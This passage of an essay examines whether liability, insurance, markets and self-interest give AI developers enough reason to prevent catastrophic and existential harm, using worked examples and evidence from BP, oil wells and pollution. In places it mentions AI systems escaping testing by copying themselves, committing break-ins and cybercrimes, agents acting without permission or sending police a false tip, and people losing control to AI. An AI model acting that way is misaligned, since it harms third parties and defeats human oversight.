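This helps only to the extent that the same remedy addresses both dangers. The developer might win its customers back by keeping their passwords away from the model, but that would not stop the model from breaking into other people's systems. Customers may even benefit from harm to outsiders. A bank that rarely checks where money comes from is convenient for some clients, and a company might be pleased with an AI agent that wins contracts by deceiving its competitors.

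### Where existential danger belongs

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout sorts accidents by whether they harm customers or third parties, and by whether they are small and frequent or large and rare. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research. Each combination comes with an example from advanced AI:

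| | Customers harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A customer follows a model's bad advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Large, rare and sudden (over $100 million) | A company uses another firm's coding agent, which puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

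Trout argues that markets do most to prevent accidents that harm customers, because customers see safety as part of a product's quality and will pay for it. Third parties don't pay the company for safety, so the law has to make it bear the cost of harming them. Trout works for an insurer and so has an interest in finding harms that markets don't prevent, but the event studies independently support the distinction between customers and third parties.

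The coding-agent example shows how quickly harm can spread beyond customers as accidents get bigger. The agent's maker has one customer in the example, the company that used the agent. If the platform serves thousands of other businesses, most of the people who lose money when it shuts down have no contract with the maker. The customer can stop buying the agent and might sue, but nothing guarantees that the maker's losses will match everyone else's.

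Loss of control belongs with the last example, in which a model escapes during testing. Anthropic has already disclosed much milder cases to investors, in which its own models carried out break-ins. In Trout's example, people catch the model and shut it down, but in an existential disaster they would fail to do so, and the harm would spread to everyone.

Almost all the victims of an existential catastrophe would be third parties. Even if the developer had a billion customers, more than seven billion living people would not be among them, and the definition of existential danger also counts the future generations who would never exist. The customers would be victims too, but only as members of the public, so switching to a safer developer years earlier would not have saved them.

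The table leaves out extreme misuse because Trout is concerned with accidents, and companies can't insure against their own deliberate attacks. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to such misuse. If a terrorist uses a model to build a biological weapon, the customer is the attacker, who chose the model because it was dangerous.

### People who act for third parties

Third parties may have no business to withdraw from an AI developer, but other people can act for them. Employees can resign, campaigners can organise boycotts, courts can award damages and regulators can impose fines. These responses make harming third parties expensive, so even a developer that cares only about money might have reason to avoid it.

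Of these, employees are probably the most promising source of pressure within the market. A frontier developer depends on a fairly small number of researchers with rare skills, so one resignation matters much more than one cancelled subscription. But an employee who leaves gives up a salary to protect strangers, which takes more than self-interest. Boycotts have a similar weakness. Customers could solve the problem in the one-cent example by leaving together, but each still does better by letting the others go first.

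Courts and regulators don't depend on anyone's generosity in this way, but relying on them takes the argument beyond market discipline. Commercial loss would then be a useful proxy for danger only where the law already made companies pay enough for the harm.

In the British study, fines for harming third parties averaged 0.19% of a company's value. They would have had to be about fourteen times larger to match what companies lost when they wronged customers or investors. According to a column about the study on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties, as they later did when banks manipulated foreign exchange markets and LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

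BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster shows what can happen when nearly everyone who could act for third parties does so. In April 2010, an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven people who worked for BP's contractors. Oil poured from BP's well for 87 days, with television coverage around the world. Most of the other victims, such as fishing crews and hotel owners, had no dealings with BP. Drivers at BP stations got the same petrol as before.

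In July 2016, BP estimated its legal and clean-up costs at $61.6 billion before tax, or about $44 billion after tax. The total included work to stop the leak and clean up, compensation for people and businesses, criminal penalties, and a settlement of roughly $20 billion with the federal government and five coastal states.

BP's petrol sales fell much less than Odwalla's juice sales, which had fallen by 90%. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2020) compared BP stations with their competitors and found that BP stations' sales volume fell by 4.2% in the month after the spill, and their profit margins by 2.9 cents a gallon. Petrol is about as easy to buy from someone else as juice, so the difference probably has a lot to do with whether the customers themselves were in danger. Much of the boycott's effect also fell on independent owners, who ran most BP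 stations, rather than on BP.

BP did lose one important customer, the US government, which suspended it from new federal contracts from November 2012 until March 2014. But the suspension followed BP's agreement to plead guilty to crimes over the disaster, so it is better evidence for the power of law than of customers.

The share price is harder to interpret. BP's shares in New York fell from about $60 before the explosion to about $27 in late June 2010, cutting the company's value by roughly $100 billion. Legal and clean-up costs eventually came to $44 billion, so more than half of that loss looks reputational. But by the end of the year the shares had recovered to about $44, leaving a loss of around $50 billion, only slightly more than the legal and clean-up costs. This is a rough comparison rather than an event study, since it ignores movements in the wider market and investors in 2010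 couldn't know the final bill. Still, the year-end figure fits the earlier research on pollution, in which legal costs explained most of what shareholders lost.

Even BP's legal liability was uncertain at first. US law capped a company's liability for economic damage from an offshore spill at $75 million, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP promised not to rely on the cap, and under pressure from the White House it agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims and other costs. A federal judge found BP grossly negligent, but not until 2014. Without the political pressure, many people along the coast might have waited years to learn whether BP owed them anything.

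## The limit on what a company can lose

BP was able to pay for the Deepwater Horizon disaster because the company was worth roughly $180 billion before the explosion, about three times the disaster's eventual pre-tax cost. A spill ten times as expensive would have bankrupted BP and left other people to bear most of the cost. But BP's shareholders would have lost no more than in a spill costing $180 billion, because either would have wiped out their entire investment in the company.

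### Why losses stop at a company's value

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. A court could order them to pay $100,000, but they would lose only $30,000, so they have no more reason to avoid the accident than if it did $30,000 of harm. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear power station that could do billions of dollars of damage, even if the plant would not be worth building if the company had to pay for all the damage. The company would also spend too little on running the plant safely.

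In the basic model, a company minimises s + p(s)L, its spending on precaution plus its expected loss. But L can't be more than the company has. If V is the company's value and H is the total harm, then even a perfect legal system, which ordered the company to pay for everything, could only make it minimise

s + p(s) × min(V, H)

where min(V, H) is the smaller of the two. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but not their houses or savings, stops victims from collecting the rest from the owners.

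The cap applies to reputational losses too. A company's market value is what investors think its future profits are worth today. Customers can leave, staff can resign and lenders can refuse to lend, but at most this reduces those profits to nothing. Legal penalties don't raise the cap either. If a disaster wipes out the whole value of a $1 trillion company and a court then awards the victims $5 trillion, the shareholders lose nothing more, so the prospect of the award gives them no extra reason to prevent the disaster.

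### A worked example

Suppose a developer that takes no precautions has a 1% chance of causing an existential disaster, and each $1 billion it spends on precaution removes about 63% of the remaining risk. In symbols,

p(s) = 0.01 × exp(−s/k), with k = $1 billion

Setting the derivative of s + p(s)L to zero gives the best spending for a company that can lose L:

s = k × ln(0.01 × L/k)

Substituting this into p(s) gives a remaining risk of k/L. The formula holds for losses above $100 billion. Below that, the company spends nothing, because even the first dollar of precaution would save it less than a dollar.

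| Loss counted | Spending on precaution | Risk left over |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 1 in 100 |
| $1 trillion | $2.3 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $4 trillion | $3.7 billion | 1 in 4,000 |
| $1,000 trillion | $9.2 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The last row represents the harm to everyone. It values each living person's life at about $120,000, which is very low, and it excludes future generations.

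A company worth $1 trillion would spend $2.3 billion on reducing the risk and then stop. Spending another $6.9 billion would cut the expected harm to the world from $1 trillion to $1 billion, but reduce the company's own expected loss by only about $1 billion. A company would reduce the risk to one in a million out of self-interest only if it were worth $1,000 trillion, several times the combined value of all the world's listed companies.

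These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows how quickly spending reduces the real danger, or whether it does so this smoothly.

A company's incentive to take care also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell shows that negligence gives companies with limited assets more reason to take care, because meeting the standard frees them from liability. But the harm in this example is too large for a negligence rule to help. Suppose the courts required $9.2 billion of precaution. A company worth $1 trillion could instead spend $2.3 billion and accept an expected loss of $1 billion. Its total cost would be $3.3 billion, so it would ignore the standard. Complying would be cheaper only for a company worth about $370 trillion or more.

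### Evidence from oil wells and factories

If the cap affects behaviour, dangerous work should tend to move to companies with little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern among hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. A large company that expects huge claims decades later has a reason to hand the hazardous stage of production to a small separate firm, which may no longer exist when workers fall ill. They linked changes in liability law in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how often small corporations entered risky industries. Federal rules on pollution and workplace safety were also expanding at the time, so liability may not explain the whole pattern.

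Oil and gas producers in Texas could escape clean-up costs by going bankrupt until a 2001 law made them buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how large and small producers responded. If the ability to escape costs through bankruptcy had been making small producers careless, they should have changed the most, and they did. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small producers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably, while large producers barely changed. Many small producers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

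Large companies can also limit their losses by putting risky work into subsidiaries. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to make a parent company pay for cleaning up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Courts in some parts of the country already followed a similar rule, and *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants there with plants where the law changed. In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose by 5–9% at the affected plants relative to the others. Production and employment didn't change measurably, but the affected plants made 15–17% fewer improvements to reduce pollution during production. The extra pollution came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries.

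A company can also sell a liability before it falls due. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells, which owners are supposed to plug when production ends. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that low-value wells tended to pass to smaller firms. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that had stayed with the same owner. Some of these sales may not have been meant to avoid plugging costs, since small firms can sometimes run old wells more cheaply.

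AI developers have the same incentive as oil companies to limit what they can lose, though an AI catastrophe would do far more harm than an oil well. A frontier developer worth $1 trillion could put its riskiest work into a subsidiary worth $1 billion and, if the courts respected the separation, stand to lose little more than $1 billion.

### When companies expect to lose less than everything

A company can lose no more than it is worth, and the people running it may expect to lose much less. One reason is that governments often rescue companies that the economy depends on. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout calls the carelessness this encourages "charity hazard" and argues that the problem is growing in AI, because US administrations of both parties increasingly see the industry as critical to the economy and national security.

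In the worked example, a company worth $1 trillion that expected the government to cover half its loss would behave as if it had $500 billion at stake, and would leave a risk of 1 in 500. If it expected the government to cover 90%, it would spend nothing on precaution. But a bailout can keep a company's services running while letting its shareholders lose everything. Trout also points out that a disaster might lead to harsh regulation instead of a rescue, so developers can't count on help.

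The people who decide on precautions may also leave before a rare disaster happens. Suppose a manager plans to stay for five years, and a disaster, if it comes, is equally likely at any time in the next twenty. The manager then faces only a quarter of the risk. If their pay rises and falls with the company's value, they will act as if a $1 trillion company had $250 billion to lose, leaving a risk of 1 in 250. Giving the manager shares solves this only if investors notice the danger early enough to push the price down while the manager is still there.

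Stock options can make executives more willing to take risks, because they profit when the share price soars but lose no more in a collapse than in an ordinary fall. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came from companies whose executives stood to gain most from a volatile share price.

The 2008 financial crisis showed that companies can fail to protect even the money they do have at stake. Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the US Federal Reserve for 18 years, had relied on lenders' self-interest to keep them from taking ruinous risks. In October 2008 he told Congress that he and others who had trusted lenders to protect their own shareholders were "in a state of shocked disbelief".

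Some bankers had already collected bonuses on loans that later failed, and some may have expected a rescue. Others thought house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country. Trout cites research suggesting that people tend either to exaggerate very small probabilities or to round them down to zero, and that managers share many of these biases. A manager who rounds a 1 in 1,000 risk down to zero will spend nothing on preventing it, however much the company could lose.

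### What the largest developers could pay

Trout was surprised to conclude, in the same article, that the judgment-proof problem is not the main one in AI. Trout tested whether developers could pay an unexpected claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets, so they could pay easily. Start-ups looked weaker in mid-2025. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and OpenAI about $300 billion, but both were losing money and might have gone bankrupt if investors had refused to put in more.

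A $20 billion claim would now be only 2% of Anthropic's $1 trillion market value. A company of that size can usually raise the cash by selling shares or borrowing, unless the disaster has also destroyed investors' confidence in it.

Trout asks readers to imagine that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, and doubts that either would act very differently. Other pressures, especially the fear of falling behind rivals, seem to matter more. The argument is plausible, but it also suggests that an extra $20 billion of liability wouldn't make them much more careful.

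The result of Trout's test is fairly clear for moderate disasters. If a disaster does $20 billion of harm and the law makes Anthropic pay for all of it, the company's loss is below the cap. The same is true at $100 billion, the financial threshold for a catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' survey. But a million deaths, the survey's other threshold, would come to $10 trillion at $10 million per life, ten times what Anthropic is worth. Extinction would leave no one to compensate, and at the same value per life the harm would come to more than $80,000 trillion, of which Anthropic could pay about 0.001%.

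Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against an existential disaster, but expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to help prevent one to the extent that the risks are correlated. In the worked example, smaller accidents would give the company a reason to spend the extra $6.9 billion only if they were expensive enough and the spending also prevented them.

### Making developers liable for more

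In the autumn of 2026, US politicians began to seriously consider making AI developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, describes growing interest in the idea after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without permission. The usual comparison is with the owner of a tiger, who in many places must pay if it hurts someone, regardless of any precautions taken.

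Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The liability would be both criminal and civil. Supporters argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

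The last of these proposals directly addresses the weakness the pollution studies found, that companies lost little beyond their legal penalties when they harmed outsiders. If Anthropic's agent did $5 billion of damage to strangers' computers, making it easier for them to sue could raise the company's loss from a small amount to nearly the full $5 billion. But no rule about who can sue, or what they must prove, can make a company pay more than it has.

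Criminal liability can reach people as well as companies. If prosecutors could charge individual executives, an executive might fear prison even when the company had nothing left to lose, because neither bankruptcy nor changing jobs would offer protection. But prison also has an upper limit, and it is no more severe for someone who risks extinction than for someone who risks a much smaller disaster.

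Kahn notes that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI and might push developers into their customers' businesses. Open-source developers give their models away, so they can't easily control how people use them or charge users enough to cover claims. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the customers' work itself, where it can supervise the model and keep the profit.

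As an alternative, senators were considering in September whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The secretary could do this before anything went wrong, so the cap on a company's losses would matter much less. But this would be direct regulation, and it would need officials who could judge which steps were reasonable.

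### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around the cap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A court can't collect enough after the worst disasters, so Weil wants it to collect earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that shows it could have caused a far worse one. The company would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk it had taken. US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil would remove that condition.

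If m is the chance of a near miss, p the chance of the disaster and H the harm it would do, the damages D need to satisfy

m × D = p × H

so D = pH/m. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a near miss in the worked example. A company that has spent $9.2 billion on precaution leaves a risk of one in a million, so pH is $1 billion and D is $10 billion. A $1 trillion company can pay that. If it has spent only $2.3 billion, the risk is 1 in 1,000 and D rises to $10 trillion. The company can't pay this, but it has a 10% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $100 billion.

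Being careful would therefore cost the company about $10 billion in total, and being careless would cost it more than $100 billion, so it chooses the same precautions that society would. The company could never pay for the disaster itself, but the expected harm from a very rare disaster can be small enough for it to pay. In this example, the method works as long as the chance of a near miss is above about 0.7%.

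This is probably the most promising way to extend liability to extreme risks, but the court has to estimate p and H. If its estimate of p is ten times too high, the damages will be too. US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be much more than nine times the compensation. A near miss that did $10 million of damage might then lead to punitive damages of around $90 million, even if the formula called for $10 billion.

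Some near misses do too little damage for anyone to sue. Kahn reports that an Anthropic agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police flagged the tip as spam and never investigated it. An incident like this might reveal something important about how an agent behaves, but a court would have little harm to assess.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is another way to make companies pay in advance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, imagines someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they would pay $1,000 on average. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save them $100 on average without insurance, but $500 in premiums with it.

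This works only if the insurer can see how careful its customers are. If it can't, a careful customer pays the same premium as a careless one, while the insurer covers much of the loss. Compulsory insurance can then make people less careful than they would be without it.

The insurance has to be compulsory because companies that can't pay for the harm have little reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. Governments can instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of money or post a bond, but they often require too little. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared the bonds that 13 US states required from oil and gas companies with the cost of plugging abandoned wells. In 11 states, the bonds didn't cover the average cost.

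Trout wants the law to make frontier developers insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, ideally through one insurer that they own together. A single insurer could inspect every developer and pay for safety research that would benefit them all. US nuclear operators jointly own a similar insurer, which requires them to join an institute that inspects their plants and uses the results when it sets premiums.

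An insurer with that much access might improve safety a great deal, but it would add little to the money at stake for the biggest developers. Adding $20 billion of coverage to a company worth $1 trillion would lower the remaining risk in the worked example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,020. Even if all US property and casualty insurers put their entire surplus of about $1.1 trillion behind one company, the risk would only fall to about 1 in 2,100.

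Insurers may not want to cover AI risks anyway. According to Trout, most existing policies don't mention AI, but more insurers are writing exclusions for it as claims increase. Policies already exclude many of the disasters that matter most here, including failures of critical infrastructure and nuclear or radiological harm.

Insurance cover can disappear quickly, as it did for pollution in the 1980s. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* reports that at least a dozen American insurers were selling pollution cover by 1983. By the end of 1984, the London companies that had shared their risk had withdrawn, and only about eight pollution insurers remained in the world. Most of these covered small businesses such as petrol stations and dry cleaners, and only two would insure heavy risks such as chemical plants, where a catastrophe was most likely.

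Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) object in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that liability and insurance have already been tried in cybersecurity, with disappointing results. Liability can encourage companies to protect themselves from lawsuits instead of their customers from harm. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, they found that lawyers often ran the investigation after a breach and discouraged written reports that a court might later obtain. This made it harder for insurers and other companies to learn how to prevent future breaches.

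Trout thinks that no-fault liability would reduce this problem, because companies would have less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness. That seems right for arguments about fault, but a company would still have reason to hide evidence that its model had caused the harm, or that the company should be charged a higher insurance premium.

Even an honest insurer would struggle to set the premium. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another has a one in a million chance. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be $20 million a year for the first and $20,000 for the second. But the first has a 99% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the second almost 100%, so the insurer can learn very little from a clean record about which developer is more dangerous. If several insurers compete, the one that most underestimates the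 danger will probably offer the lowest price and win the customer.

Trout is more optimistic because insurers have learned to charge extra for uncertain risks and regulators make them plan for bad years. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence, which means preparing for a loss expected once in 200 years. But a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year is five times rarer.

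For disasters too large for any insurer, Trout has suggested that the government could charge developers a premium based on the risk they create. The premium would in effect be a tax on risk, since nobody could make a claim after extinction. In the worked example, a company that left a risk of 1 in 1,000 would owe $1 trillion, its entire value, while one that reduced the risk to 1 in 1,000,000 would owe $1 billion, so only the safer company could afford the premium. Officials would have to tell the two companies apart before either had caused a disaster. If they overestimated the safer company's risk by a factor of ten, they would charge it $10 billion, more than it had spent on precaution.

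## Disasters that leave no one to punish the company

A company pays a tax on risk before a disaster, but customers, investors and courts usually punish it afterwards, which they can do only if they survive.

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. In 1954, two of them broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. People who had not been on board were able to punish de Havilland and learn from its mistake. The British government grounded the Comet, de Havilland lost its lead to Boeing, and engineers everywhere learned to take metal fatigue more seriously.

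Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* that trial and error can't work for existential danger, because nobody gets to learn from the error. People have developed their institutions and habits for managing risk by living through accidents, epidemics and wars, but they have never experienced an existential disaster. Bostrom concludes that people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before such a disaster has ever happened.

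Extinction would end the company's profits, which is why the worked example in the previous section counted the company's whole value as lost. But this loss would not penalize carelessness, because a careful company would lose just as much if its rival caused the disaster. Boeing gained customers after the Comet crashes, but no company would survive extinction to benefit from having been careful. The only incentive left is the owners' wish to stay alive and keep earning money.

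People might survive a permanent loss of control over AI and still be unable to punish the company responsible. Suppose AI systems ran a country's power stations, banks and food distribution, and people could no longer switch them off or change what they did. Even if everyone knew which company had built the systems, cancelling their subscriptions would not give them back control. A court could order the company to shut the systems down, but the company wouldn't be able to obey. If a small group had used AI to seize power permanently, the company's leaders might belong to that group and control the courts.

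If people reversed an AI takeover after a year, the survivors could still bankrupt the company and ban its products. But because people would have recovered, the takeover would be a catastrophe and not an existential disaster.

### Developers would die too

Developers have a reason to avoid extinction that doesn't depend on anyone punishing them. A factory owner who poisons a river can live upstream, but an AI developer who causes human extinction dies with everyone else. Some people therefore doubt that existential danger gives developers an incentive to be reckless. Rational developers who knew all the relevant facts would have no obvious reason to race towards their own deaths.

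On this view, the main problem is that nobody can easily predict what widespread use of AI will do over several decades, so developers may act unwisely without being selfish. A tax on dangerous systems makes sense if developers are ignoring harm to others, but if they don't know which systems are dangerous, research into how AI is likely to develop might help more.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argued in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that someone who stands to gain personally may take more risk than is good for everyone, even if they strongly want humanity to survive. This is because most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people.

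In one of Grace's examples, someone can pay $10,000 for a human lawyer or $100 for an AI lawyer. They believe that systems like the AI lawyer are gradually disempowering humanity, and they care about that. But their own choice adds very little to the problem, so they choose the AI lawyer and save $9,900.

In another example, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest model so far. They believe that models will become an existential threat at some size, and think there is a 1% chance that this one has reached it. Cancelling the project would badly damage their career. If they value humanity's future at ten times their career, they would sacrifice up to a tenth of their career to avoid a 1% risk to humanity's future. They will deploy the model if cancelling would set their career back by more than that.

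The same reasoning can be expressed in dollars. Someone who values their own life at $10 million, close to the figure US government agencies use, should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. A founder who expects to make $2 billion from a model stands to gain 20,000 times that amount. If everyone alive valued their life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of everyone's death would be worth $800 trillion to humanity.

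### What the sum leaves out

Taken literally, the sum implies that the founder would accept certain death for $11 million. The $10 million figure only describes what people will pay to avoid small risks, and rich people will usually pay more.

A better version assumes that every doubling of a person's wealth improves their life by the same amount. It also requires choosing a level of wealth at which the formula gives life no value, here a rather arbitrary $10,000. Someone with $1 million would then value their life at about $4.6 million, and someone with $5 billion at about $66 billion. The billionaire would still accept a 1% risk of death to gain about $700 million, or a 5% risk to double their fortune.

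This depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. If its appeal falls much faster than the formula assumes, a billionaire would accept hardly any risk of death for more money. But founders may also want fame, power or a scientific achievement, and $5 billion doesn't make them the first to build a superintelligent machine.

The founder also bears only part of the cost of precautions. If they own 2% of the company, each dollar it spends on safety costs them two cents. A founder who would personally pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death would therefore want the company to spend up to $5 million to remove that risk. That is still very little compared with the billions in the worked example.

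Most founders also care about other people. A founder who values the lives of four relatives as highly as their own would pay $500,000 to avoid the same risk. Concern for strangers adds much more because there are so many of them. If the founder values each of eight billion lives only a millionth as much as their own, they should pay an extra $800 million.

This is probably the best reason to put some trust in developers' motives. But it relies on conscience, and a founder with a conscience would care about those people even if the company had nothing to lose. It's also easy to overestimate how much people will give up for strangers. AI Impacts notes that people rarely send much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it, and that many say they don't care about humanity's long-run survival for its own sake.

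Adam Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that a man would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, but would sleep soundly after an earthquake killed a hundred million strangers in China. Smith added that the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing those people to save his finger. AI developers take a small and disputed chance of killing everyone, which is much easier to accept than knowingly sacrificing millions of people.

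Self-preservation can even be a reason to hurry. Anthropic told investors that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Suppose a 60-year-old founder thinks that building powerful AI five years sooner would raise their chance of surviving an illness by three percentage points and the risk of human extinction by one. If they care only about staying alive, they should build it sooner. People born a century later would have had the cures either way, so the founder's haste gives them almost no benefit and adds one percentage point to the chance that they never exist.

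Self-preservation restrains developers even less if they doubt the danger. A founder who puts the risk of death at 1 in 10,000 would pay only $1,000 to avoid it. The people who build the most dangerous systems may be the ones who worry least. If ten people could start the same project, and their estimates of the danger ranged from 0.01% to 30%, the person who started it would probably have one of the lowest estimates.

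Some developers take the danger seriously and keep working. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to The State of AI, an online publication, Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's job is to reduce the danger, so staying may be consistent with wanting to live. Others stay because they think a rival would build the technology anyway.

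A company can replace a researcher who resigns, but a chief executive who feared for their life could move money and computers from making models more capable to making them safer. Self-preservation is therefore most useful when the person in charge believes in the danger, expects it soon and thinks the company can reduce it.

### Why share prices hardly reflect extinction

Investors might seem better placed than founders to judge the danger objectively, since they have less pride at stake. If they expected a reckless company to cause a disaster that left no one to punish it, they could punish it beforehand by selling its shares and driving down the price.

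This doesn't work for extinction, because no share pays anything in a world without people. Let p be the chance that AI causes extinction, and let A and B be two developers. If A would be worth V(A) in a world that survives, and B would be worth V(B), then ignoring other discounts their values today are

A = (1 − p) × V(A)

B = (1 − p) × V(B)

The probability p that humanity does not survive lowers both companies' values by the same proportion, whichever company creates the danger. Suppose p is 1% and the danger comes entirely from B. If humanity were certain to survive, A would be worth $100 billion, and B would be worth $105 billion because it spends less on safety. With the risk, A is worth $99 billion today and B about $104 billion. B is worth more despite being reckless, and the danger it creates has cost A's shareholders $1 billion.

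Selling B's shares wouldn't protect investors either. They could move the money into A's shares, gold or a bank account, but all of these would be worthless after extinction.

Company B's shares might fall below company A's if B's recklessness also makes it more likely to have a survivable accident or provoke a government ban. But investors would be responding to the risk of an accident or ban, so B's share price would recover if it found a way to avoid both, even if it did nothing to make extinction less likely.

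Extinction lowers prices even less if it is years away. At an interest rate of 10%, the first 20 years account for about 85% of the value of a steady income that lasts forever. An investor who was certain that the world would end in 20 years should therefore still pay about 85% of the normal price for a company with steady profits. The discount would be larger for a young company whose profits are mostly far in the future.

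Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) made fun of this problem in a set of joke risk factors published before Anthropic's share sale. The imaginary company invites investors to value it by its "terminal value", the usual term for profits beyond the years an analyst forecasts, and then reconsiders the word.

Shareholders as a group have a strong reason to care about extinction risk. The world's listed companies are worth well over $100 trillion, so removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth more than $1 trillion to their owners. A pension fund that owned a small part of every company would gain overall if B gave up its extra $5 billion. But a fund that owned 0.1% of every company would get only 0.1% of the benefit from a campaign to change B, and might not have enough votes to succeed.

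### What interest rates can reveal

Extinction risk might affect interest rates even though it does little to separate one company from another. People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. In early 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this idea to work out what investors expected from AI. In a simplified version of their argument, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

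r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is how fast consumption per person grows, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Extinction risk raises r through δ. Rapid economic growth raises r through g, because people who expect to be much richer later want to spend some of that future wealth now.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and g is 1.5%. Without extinction risk, r is 2.5%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 3.5%, and growth of 10% a year without that risk would raise it to 11%. If investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term rates should therefore be high whether they thought it would go well or badly. Rates were low in early 2023, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors didn't expect either outcome within 30 years.

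Interest rates are a better test of whether investors expect near-certain upheaval than of whether they expect moderate danger. A 10% chance of extinction over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, which would raise rates by only about a third of a percentage point. Changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can easily hide an increase that small. Low rates in 2023 are therefore evidence against a widespread belief in imminent catastrophe, but investors could have agreed with many of the worried experts without a noticeable effect on rates.

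Critics also doubt that investors who foresee extinction can profit from it. These investors could bet that interest rates will rise, but they would make money only if other investors came to share their fear before the disaster. They could also borrow heavily and spend the money in the time left, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, so a few very worried people can't move the market interest rate.

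Even a perfect estimate of δ would give only the total danger. A developer that doubled its contribution to that danger would pay no more to borrow than a careful rival with the same chance of repaying its debts.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic had to describe existential danger to investors when it filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, and Mills puts Meta's at 15,600. Long lists of risks are common when companies first sell shares, as Jay Ritter, who studies such sales, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), but warnings about human extinction are unusual.

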